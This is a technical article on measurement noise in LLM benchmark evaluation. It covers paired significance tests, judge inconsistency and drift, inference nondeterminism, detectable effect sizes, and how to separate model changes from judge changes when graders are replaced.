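Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time. But both models answered the same items, so we can compare them item by item. Suppose both were right on 335 items and both wrong on 115, while only the successor was right on 35 and only the old model was right on 15.

The 450 items on which the models agree don't help decide which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 50, called discordant pairs, would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 50 tosses has a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1. The actual net gain is 20, which is 2.8 standard deviations. This paired comparison is McNemar's test. An exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, and the chance of 35 or more heads in 50 tosses is 0.33%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends the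 exact test for checking whether a compressed model has lost accuracy, because the test can detect small losses that are easy to dismiss when comparing averages.

The ratio doubled without any new data, but only because few items changed between right and wrong. If 63 items had been gained and 43 lost, the net gain would still be 20, but the ratio would be 1.9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many suites, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For a model at 70% on 500 items, that is 2.05 points, so a four-point gain is typically borderline. The rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' marks, while the models in the example have a correlation of 0.76. Successive versions of one model may well be that similar, but only the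 item-level marks can confirm it. Readers of a leaderboard that publishes only averages have to use the rule of thumb.

### A judge that flips 3% of its verdicts

Now suppose an LLM judge grades the responses and, in each run, flips each mark at random with 3% probability.

1. A model with c correct responses can expect 0.97c + 0.03(500 − c) marks of "correct". That is 344 for the old model and 362.8 for its successor, so the expected net gain falls from 20 to 18.8.
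2. A discordant pair stays discordant if the judge flips neither mark or both, which has a probability of 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418. About 47.1 of the 50 survive.
3. A pair on which the models agree becomes discordant if the judge flips exactly one mark, with a probability of 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582. This adds about 26.2 of the 450.
4. The total is 73.3 discordant pairs, and 18.8/√73.3 = 2.2.

Most of the problem comes from the third step, where the judge's errors create disagreements between models that performed equally. The result also varies from one grading run to the next. With 1,000 marks, the net gain has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 5.4 items, so two runs on the same responses could easily give ratios of 1.6 and 2.8.

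A judge with a 3% flip rate would give different verdicts on 5.8% of responses between two runs, which is within the range Ayyagari measured for judges choosing between two responses. Taking the majority of three verdicts would cut the flip rate to 0.26% and bring the ratio back to about 2.8. Majority voting would help real judges less, because they tend to be inconsistent mostly on a few close calls.

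### Running the candidate model again

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so two thirds of the variance in its score comes from its answers and one third from the choice of items. Averaging two runs cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

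Averaging over many runs can help more in a paired comparison. The same items are hard for similar models, so much of the item variation cancels, but the randomness in their answers does not. Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds item noise once the comparison is paired. On MATH-500, the standard error from items was typically less than half that from answers. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable with one unpaired run each. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

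If the grader is a judge, an evaluator can use the budget to collect new responses or to regrade old ones. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about office documents, measured how much the score varied in each case. The team collected three sets of responses from each of three models and had a panel of three judges grade each set three times. The score's standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 points across new responses and 0.15 to 0.18 across regradings. Collecting new responses was therefore the better use of the budget, though a single judge's scores on a smaller suite might vary more between gradings.

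Those nine results per model come from three sets of responses, each appearing three times, so they are not independent. For GPT-5.5 Thinking, the team correctly based its interval on the three sets and got ±1.11 points. Treating the nine results as independent would have given about ±0.3 points.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate answer noise in served models. As with judges, rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed, are not the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

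The result changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches to stay fast, so one customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses matched. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for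 serving models, built on the lab's work.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, like batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors change a model's responses. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can change the rest of the chain of thought. Rerunning an old model on new hardware may therefore give a different score even at temperature zero.

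Deterministic serving makes a run reproducible, which helps when looking for faults, but it doesn't make the score more precise. Miller illustrates this with a set of true/false items on which the model's chance of being right is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, the variance per item is 1/12 from the items plus 1/6 from the answers, or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is either always right or always wrong on each item. The answer variance disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, are consistent with this. Most of the variance came from the items at a temperature of 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8, with about the same total. Miller advises evaluators to leave the temperature alone unless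 they want to study the model at the new setting.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each item is drawn independently from the pool. Many suites contain several questions about one text or the same question in several languages, and a model that misreads the text will probably miss several questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model when he treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 when he allowed for the groups. For MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

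In a paired comparison, a score change is weaker evidence when the gains and losses come in groups. Suppose the 500 items in the example are 100 passages with five questions each, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.2 within a passage. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the ratio drops from 2.8 to 2.1.

### The smallest change a suite can detect

An evaluator can work out before running anything whether a suite is large enough. A real improvement of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it. To detect an improvement 80% of the time, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Miller's formula is

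smallest detectable change = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σA²/K + σB²/K)/n],

where ω² is the variance across items of the true difference between the models, σA² and σB² are the answer variances of the two models, and K is the number of runs of each. The table applies it to single runs of two models with accuracies near 70%. The middle column assumes that they differ on 10% of the items, as in the example, and the last uses Wang's rule of thumb.

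| Items | Very similar models | Typical models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points | 12.8 points |
| 200 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new suites, based on an example that aims to detect a three-point difference. (The example sets ω² to 1/9, but its own assumptions give 1/12, which would lower the requirement from 969 questions to about 730.) On a suite of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, running each model ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable change from about 13 points to about 7.

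Agents need repeated runs even more, since each task gives them many chances to take a different path. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

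*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation, based on ten-run data from the same benchmark, that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. A standard deviation of 1.5 points gives the same numbers. The difference between two nine-run averages then has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/9) = 0.71 points, and 2.8 times that is 2.0.

These thresholds apply to one planned comparison. A leaderboard with many models involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for significance testing, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

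### This suite, or the ability behind it?

The calculation for 9 and 36 runs shows how many runs are needed to tell which model does better on those 500 tasks. It doesn't account for the choice of tasks, which adds uncertainty and widens the interval when the question is whether the same model would do better on 500 other tasks of the same kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls performance on the fixed suite benchmark accuracy and performance on the larger pool of tasks generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

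Suppose that a fifth of the variance in the four-point example comes from the items and the rest from the models' answers, which is roughly the split that Wang found on MATH-500. The 95% margins around the measured difference would be:

| Runs of each model | These 500 items | The pool of similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.5 points | ±2.7 points |
| 4 | ±1.2 | ±1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±1.2 |

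The distinction hardly matters here with one run, but with many runs the evaluator can be almost certain which model is better on the suite and still be unsure which is better at the kind of work the suite represents. Claims about a model's ability therefore need the wider interval. Wang argues that the narrower interval is appropriate only if the particular items matter in themselves, as in a driving test whose questions are public. A company's private set of requests that its product must handle is a similar case.

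In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 59.35% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.83%, and their intervals do not overlap. The intervals reflect only the variation between sets of responses, so they support a ranking on the benchmark's 120 questions but don't show that the lead would hold on a new set of questions. The 5,414 statements that the judges checked don't show this either, because they come from the same 120 questions, about 45 per question.

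On LLM-judged leaderboards, the choice of prompts can matter much more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari resampled the prompts and the judge's repeated verdicts separately to see which neighbouring models on a ten-model leaderboard could be told apart. With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging Arena-Hard, resampling only the verdicts left three of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved, and resampling only the prompts left six. Resampling both also left six, so a perfectly consistent judge would have resolved no more pairs. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the result from resampling prompts also includes noise from the models' answers.

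The choice of judge adds error separate from any inconsistency in one judge's marks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 responses for safety. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. A larger suite does not average out differences in strictness. If the same judge grades both models, its overall strictness largely cancels out of the comparison, but any favouritism towards one model does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also states that collecting more items does not reduce the error that arises when judges disagree about which systems are better. An interval calculated from one judge's marks therefore applies only to the score that judge would give.

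### Four model lines over three generations

A standard error shows how much scores would vary if nothing had changed. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), tested on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each benchmark had a fixed set of 200 items, which every model answered under three prompts. Code extracted an option letter from each response, so no judge was involved.

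Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next. Some of that movement would occur by chance, so the researchers simulated scores with no real change between generations. They pooled each model line's results over its three generations, drew random scores from the pooled rate and measured the average movement between generations. The simulated average was 2.2 points, and the observed average was 3.6 times as large. The observed average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points when they left out any one benchmark or model line. Declines made up 47.5% of the changes.

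The simulation treats a model's results under the three prompts as independent, although they come from the same items. If the second and third prompts added no information, the chance movement would be √3 times as large, or about 3.8 points, and the observed movement would still be twice that. The simulation also ignores that all generations answered the same items, so it overestimates the chance movement. The researchers kept only the totals, so nobody can run a paired test on their data. Even so, sampling error is unlikely to explain most of the movement.

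Its cause is much less clear. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. The third generation may have become less truthful, or the letter extraction may have misread more of its answers, especially since responses were limited to 64 tokens. Some generations also differed in size, though the average change was still 7.7 points between generations of the same size. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues conclude only that a score from one generation should not be carried over to the next without a new test, and they do not extend this to larger or closed models.

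To measure how often a served model's marks change by chance, an evaluator can collect its responses repeatedly and grade them the same way each time. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) did this for a range of served models. The typical model's marks differed between collections on 2.8% of items under a stable judge, but on 25% under a grader that scored similarity to stored answers and had a sensitive cut-off. One service's marks differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with the 2.0% expected by chance for that service, although the model's name had stayed the same.

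## What happens to scores when the judge is replaced or altered?

An LLM judge usually runs on the same kind of commercial service as the models it grades, so it too can change while its name stays the same. Judge drift, a change over time in the marks a judge gives to the same responses, has four common causes:

- An upgrade. The evaluator moves to a newer or stronger model on purpose.
- A silent change. The provider alters the model, or the way it runs the model, without changing the name.
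- An edit. Someone rewords the grading prompt or changes the parser that reads the verdicts.
- A retirement. The provider withdraws the model, and the evaluator has to find another judge.

A silent change to the judge is the hardest to notice because it leaves no trace in the evaluator's own records. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring search results and recommendations, treats this as a long-term risk of using a commercial judge. To indicate the possible damage, the team cites the effect of a comparable change in prompt or response format. That change moved the AUC by about 0.04 with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and GPT-5 and Gemini became materially worse. AUC is the chance that a judge ranks a random good result above a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

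### Three versions of one grading prompt

Editing a judge prompt can change scores even when the responses stay the same. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Zhu had ChatGPT grade the same eight stored Gemini responses out of 10 under three versions of the judge prompt. The average score was 0.0 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. The judge found that all eight responses lacked the required three-part structure under the first version, but that none did under the other two.

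For comparison, making the candidate models' own instructions less explicit lowered their average over 48 responses from 7.69 to 2.75. Eight responses are too few to show how much an ordinary edit changes a score, but the candidate model cannot have caused any of the 10-point difference. A few lines of code could also have checked for three sections, and rewording the prompt would not have affected that result. Zhu advises evaluators to keep the judge version fixed and never to pool scores from different versions.

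Pooling can also happen by accident. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to detect judge drift, a judge re-marked 1,498 responses under a deliberately stricter prompt. A content filter blocked three of them, so those three kept their old marks. Three marks make no difference among 1,498, but a leaderboard whose code fills gaps this way mixes marks from two graders.

### Pinned versions and stored weights

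Providers sell access to dated versions of their models, called snapshots, and customers can "pin" one to keep using it as newer versions come out. Pinning prevents accidental upgrades only until the provider shuts the snapshot down. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest retirement date for each model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027. In Anthropic's earlier schedule, the Claude Opus 4.1 snapshot of August 5, 2025 had an earliest retirement date of August 5, 2026, so users could count on exactly one year.

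On June 11, 2026, OpenAI notified developers that its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 would stop working on December 11, the website Private DevOps reported. A team that adopted this snapshot as its judge on its release would have had it for 16 months. Developers using chatgpt-4o-latest got only three months' notice, from November 18, 2025 to February 17, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

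Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday, but unless it does, evaluators cannot use a retired model as a judge.

Judges with open weights don't have this problem. An evaluator who stores the weights and the code that runs them can use the same judge for as long as suitable hardware exists. The evaluator can also confirm that the weights haven't changed by checking the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Marks may still vary a little between machines because of rounding, and the evaluator has to pay for the hardware and choose from the models whose developers publish weights. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, chose the open model Qwen3 235B to play the customer in one of its agent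 benchmarks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that it did so partly because the same version would remain available.

### Old and new judges on the same proposals

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer judges are stricter, as many people expect. They compared three pairs of neighbouring open-weight versions: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. All six judges used the same rubric prompt to mark the same machine-learning research proposals, without reference answers. Zhang and Yang stored each judge's exact weights, and fixed their prompts and analysis before collecting the marks at each stage.

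The 348 proposals came from conference submissions from 2022 to 2026, for which human reviewers had recorded scores and flaws. Zhang and Yang set aside 48 of them as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The main results use 220 of the remaining 300 for Qwen and Gemma, and all 300 for Mistral.

Newer judges were sometimes more lenient than the versions before them. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations of the marks (95% interval 0.24 to 0.43), or about half a mark. Mistral-Small 3.2 was more lenient than its predecessor by 0.45 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than its predecessor by 0.11 standard deviations, but this difference could be due to chance.

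These averages hide most of what happened. Zhang and Yang describe a judge with the formula

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b).

Here z(x) lists the judge's ratings of proposal x on criteria such as soundness and novelty, and w lists the weight of each criterion. The constant b sets how strict the judge is, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a mark. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g.

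For an invented example, take four proposals with these opinions out of 10:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Novelty | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The old judge gives soundness three times the weight of novelty, so A gets (3 × 8 + 4)/4 = 7.

### A shifted scale

If only b changes, every mark moves by the same amount.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
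| Old judge | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| New judge | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.75 |

The order is the same, and subtracting 1 from the new marks restores the old ones. The shift still matters if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, the old judge passes two proposals and the new judge passes all four.

Qwen came closest to this pattern. Its shift was nearly the same on the anchors as on the other proposals, and the new version, Qwen 3.6, was better at telling clean proposals from flawed ones. The gap between their average marks grew from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations. Qwen 3.6 gave higher marks than Qwen 3.5 even though its written explanations cited more defects per proposal.

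### A changed order

If w changes, some proposals overtake others. Here the new judge gives novelty three times the weight of soundness.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| New judge | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5.75 |

The average is unchanged, although A and C have swapped places.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest. It was more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the top third, so the differences mostly cancelled out in the average. The change was probably an improvement, because Gemma 4 agreed best of all six judges with the reviewers' soundness scores, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A new judge can therefore be more accurate than the old one and still give marks that aren't comparable with the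 earlier ones.

### Lost resolution

If g becomes almost flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same mark.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| New judge | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same mark. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the judge was just somewhat more lenient.

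Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 also changed 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but much of this was noise. When Mistral-Small 3.1 marked the proposals a second time, 38% of its top 30% changed, and Zhang and Yang attribute only about 14 points of the turnover to the new version. Adding those 14 points to the two versions' average turnover between repeats, about 20%, gives 34%, not 59%, so the two analyses probably differed in which proposals they used or how they handled ties. The top 30% also depended heavily on how the code broke ties, because the new judge gave equal marks to 86% of pairs. The version change had a larger effect on Gemma's top 30%, at 35 points above the noise.

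Mistral-Small 3.2 apparently still took the content of the proposals into account. Its explanations were specific to each proposal, and when prompted only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the clean ones, which its predecessor did not. It failed at turning this assessment into a number. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning reduced the most common mark's share of marks on the anchors from 90% to 65%, while changing the temperature made little difference.

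The collapse was also specific to the task. When Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 reviewed 48 short programs, half with a planted bug, 3.2 told good code from bad about as well as 3.1, although it was more lenient by 0.79 standard deviations. Qwen had shifted clearly on proposals but hardly shifted on code. Evaluators therefore have to check a new judge on each kind of item it will grade.

### Why adjusting the average does not restore the order

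In the changed-order example, the old judge gave both C and D a 5, while the new judge gives C a 7 and D a 5. A formula that converts old marks into new ones uses only the old mark, so it must give C and D the same result, and at least one will be wrong. Adding a constant or stretching the scale also fails for A and C, because it keeps A ahead of C and the new judge puts C ahead.

A judge prefers x to y when w·(z(x) − z(y)) is positive, so changing the weights w can reverse its preference. For A and C, the difference in opinions is 4 for soundness and −4 for novelty. The old weights (3/4 and 1/4) give 3 − 1 = 2 and the new weights (1/4 and 3/4) give 1 − 3 = −2, so the preference switches from A to C. Zhang and Yang prove that if the proposals are varied enough, the preference between some pair will always reverse unless the new weights are a multiple of the old ones.

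In their data, the best straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the spread in the differences between old and new marks, for both Qwen and Gemma. For Gemma, this is good evidence that the order changed, because the differences were repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81 between two separate rounds of marking. For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so much of the remaining spread may have been noise.

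A conversion can also do harm if the anchors cover too little of the scale. Gemma 3 gave every anchor a mark from 6 to 8. A line fitted to 24 of them was far too steep, and it increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 standard deviations to 0.74.

Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer judges differed from the older ones because they knew more. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, which should close a gap due to knowledge. The gap narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. But the lists contained few of the flaws that reviewers had found, so facts chosen by experts might narrow the gap more.

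### A check before switching judges

Zhang and Yang turn their three kinds of change into a test that takes about 200 judge calls. Both judges mark the anchors several times, and the evaluator then asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | One mark makes up more than half of the total, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new judge |
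| Has the order changed? | The two judges agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Regrade the old responses, or keep the old judge |
| Has the scale shifted? | The judges disagree about pass or fail on more than 10% of anchors | Convert the old marks |

For the second question, agreement means Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two sets of marks put the items in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

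The clean and flawed anchors are essential because a judge may give sensible-looking marks and still be unable to tell clean anchors from flawed ones. About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked well. The gap in marks between the two groups was not a reliable warning by itself. When the researchers resampled the anchors, the gap flagged the broken Mistral judge only about half the time, whereas the share of the most common mark was far above the limit.

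Zhang and Yang then tried the test on two pairs of commercial models that had played no part in its design. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, giving the anchors an average mark of 5.25 rather than 5.96, a shift of 0.45 standard deviations. It still separated clean from flawed proposals well, but the two judges disagreed about pass or fail on 12.5% of the anchors, so the recommendation was to convert the old marks. On the 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the judges disagreed on 32.7%. A conversion fitted to the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19.1%. In the second pair, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more lenient than V4 Flash, the tier below it, by 0.42 standard deviations.

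The anchors understated the shift for GPT but overstated it for Gemma (0.30 compared with 0.11), so a result close to a limit needs a larger sample.

The second question is stricter than these recommendations suggest. On the anchors, GPT-5.4 agreed with itself at 0.89 and GPT-5.5 at 0.92, but they agreed with each other at only 0.85. Under the rule, their order had changed and the evaluator should regrade. Zhang and Yang recommended conversion because the limits they had fixed for this trial covered only the first and third questions. Qwen, Gemma and Mistral also fail the order test. For Qwen, agreement was 0.65 between versions and 0.78 and 0.72 within them. An evaluator who followed the table literally would have regraded or kept the old judge in every case with published figures, because the rule makes no allowance for changes in order that are real but small.

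A forced replacement may be worse than an upgrade, particularly if the evaluator has to switch to another company's model. Across the twelve pairings of judges from different families, the average score shifted by up to 1.6 standard deviations, and 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed.

All of these figures come from rubric marks, which leave the judge to decide how much soundness matters compared with novelty. A judge that only checks whether "0.75" matches a reference answer of 3/4 has far less to decide, so the results may be a poor guide to marking against reference answers.

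### A public index changes its graders

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced new graders for three of the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, an average of several tests. GPT-5.6 Luna took over from three older models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Old grader |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | GPT-4o |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | Qwen3 235B |
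| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and willingness to admit ignorance | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |

In all three, the grader compares a response with a stored answer. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, generally upwards, and the same models stayed at the top. Muse Spark 1.2 rose the most, by 2.7 points. The new grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, is also on the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis gave its score as 51 in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), published on July 9, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave it as 52 on August 17.

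This looks much milder than the shifts on research proposals, but the index dilutes changes in individual benchmarks. The August update also moved τ³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents, to new task versions and a corrected grader. In the next version of the index, τ³-Banking and the three regraded benchmarks together made up 35% of the score. If the weights were similar in August, a one-point rise in the index would mean an average rise of almost three points on those four tests, and Muse Spark's rise would mean an average of almost eight. Because both changes came in the same update, the published index scores cannot show how much of the difference came from the new judge.

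Artificial Analysis applied the new version to all its published results, so readers could still compare the models on the site with one another, but they could not compare a score from July with one from late August. The August entry in its version history lists only the new graders and the τ³-Banking update, so it is unclear whether Artificial Analysis regraded the old responses or ran the models again. The version history does record regrading for two later grading changes, to the benchmarks SciCode and CritPt.

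AA-Omniscience had three graders between January and August 2026. Artificial Analysis had to make the first change because Google had deprecated the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash it was using. It also replaced the grader for AA-LCR, an open-weight model that nobody could have withdrawn, with a commercial model that had agreed well with human judgment in the company's tests. The new grader may be more accurate, but it will eventually have to be replaced too.

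### Keeping an old judge or replacing it

Keeping the same judge rules out a new judge as the cause of a score change, but the judge's error rates can still change as the models being graded improve. This happened with the mathematics judges that Singh and colleagues trained on older models' responses.

Even before any training as judges, the three models that Singh and colleagues started from scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer responses, so specialised training was not the only cause. Newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot, at least for small judges without reference answers.

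Judges retrained on newer responses were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such responses than the original judges, and 4.1 points more accurate on average. On the older models' responses, they ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better, and were 1.1 points worse on average. An updated judge can therefore grade the old part of a leaderboard almost as accurately as the judge it replaces. It may still give different verdicts, because two judges that are each right 57% of the time can be right about different responses.

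Replacing a judge makes most sense when it has to work out the answers itself and the models it grades have become as capable as it is. Yang, Hou and Yang found that most of the upgrades to newer releases they tested brought no reliable gain in accuracy. Evaluators can also replace some judges and keep others. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis updated the judges that compare pairs of responses in its AA-Briefcase benchmark, but not the rubric judges. It always assigns a given rubric check to the same judge.

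Regrading all stored responses with the new judge makes the scores of old and new models comparable again. For 30 models and 500 items, this takes 15,000 judge calls, about as many as Zhang and Yang made in their whole study. If a team has not kept the responses and the old models are no longer available, it can stay with the old judge or start a new series of scores.

The order test needs repeated marks from the old judge. A team that uses a commercial judge has to collect them before the provider shuts down that snapshot, because it may have no way to get them afterward.

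## How can a change in the model be told apart from a change in the judge?

An evaluator who has kept the old model's responses can usually tell a change in the model from a change in the judge. A stored response stays the same, so if two judges mark it differently, the model cannot be the reason.

### Two sets of responses, two judges

Suppose a team graded one model's responses last year and has now graded its successor's with a newer judge, and the score rose from 70 to 76. To find out how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the judge, the team has each judge grade both sets of responses.

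| | Old judge | New judge | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's responses | 70 | 73 | +3 |
| New model's responses | 72 | 76 | +4 |
| Model effect | +2 | +3 | |

The six-point increase can be divided between the model and the judge in two ways. Changing the model first takes the score from 70 to 72 to 76, so the model adds 2 points and the judge adds 4. Changing the judge first takes it from 70 to 73 to 76, so each adds 3. The one-point difference between the two results is the interaction, (76 − 72) − (73 − 70) = 1.

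The successor is 2 points better by the old judge's standard and 3 points better by the new judge's, and neither split is more correct. The simplest way to fix the board is to replace the 70 with 73, so that both scores come from the new judge.

The interaction could mean that one of the judges favours one model's style, or only that the new judge is more accurate. For example, if the true gain is 3.3 points and Youden's J is 0.6 for the old judge and 0.9 for the new one, the score rises by about 2 points under the old judge and 3 under the new one without any favouritism. Telling these explanations apart requires human grades for some of the responses.

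Some of these differences could be due to chance. Suppose that, on a suite of 500 items, the new judge raised 28 marks and lowered 13 on the old responses, and raised 30 and lowered 10 on the new ones. In a paired test, the two judge effects are 2.3 and 3.2 standard deviations, so both are probably real. The interaction is 5 items, with a standard deviation of about √(41 + 40), or 9, so it could easily be chance. The model effect is also doubtful. If the models' marks differ on about 50 items, a gain of 10 items is 1.4 standard deviations and a gain of 15 is 2.1, which is much weaker evidence than the board's rise of 30 items seemed to provide.

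The team should also have the old judge mark the old responses a second time. If the new marks differ from the recorded ones on 30 items but the average is still 70, many of the 41 differences between the judges may be ordinary inconsistency from one run to the next. If the new average is 67, the old judge has probably changed since last year, even if it still has the same name.

The model effect includes anything else that altered the responses, such as a new prompt, another provider or leaked test items. Regrading separates changes in the judge from changes in the responses, but it does not show why the responses changed.

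### When the old judge or the old responses are gone

If the provider has withdrawn the old judge, the team cannot obtain the 72. It still has the recorded 70, the regraded 73 and the 76, which give a judge effect of 3 points on the old responses and a model effect of 3 points by the new judge's standard. That is enough to keep updating the board, but the team cannot find out whether the old judge would have shown the same gain.

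Losing the old responses does more damage. If the old judge is still available, it can mark the new responses. That gives the score of 72, and so a model effect of 2 points and a judge effect of 4. But the new judge can't mark the old responses, so the old model's score under the new judge has to be estimated. Adding the judge effect to its recorded score of 70 gives 74, when the true figure is 73. The error equals the interaction between model and judge, and a leaderboard that uses this method adds another such error each time it replaces its judge. If the old judge is gone too, only the 70 and the 76 remain, and any split of the six points between model and judge is a guess.

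The team can run the old model again if it is still available, but the new run adds answer noise and the effects of any changes in the harness. Keeping the original responses is much easier, since five hundred responses of a thousand words each take up about 3 megabytes.

### Anchor sets

Regrading when the judge is switched works only if the team knows about the switch. To catch silent changes, evaluators can have the judge regrade an anchor set of saved responses, usually ones with human marks, at regular intervals. The responses stay the same, so a systematic change in their marks points to the judge, its prompt, its parser or the machines it runs on. If the judge now agrees with the human marks more often, it has probably improved.

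A small anchor set reveals only large shifts. Suppose a judge changes and its verdicts now differ from its earlier ones on 8% of responses. With 200 anchors, the pass rate has to shift by about 5.6 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 500 anchors, the required shift is 3.5 points. A test with either number of anchors would often miss the three-point judge effect in the example.

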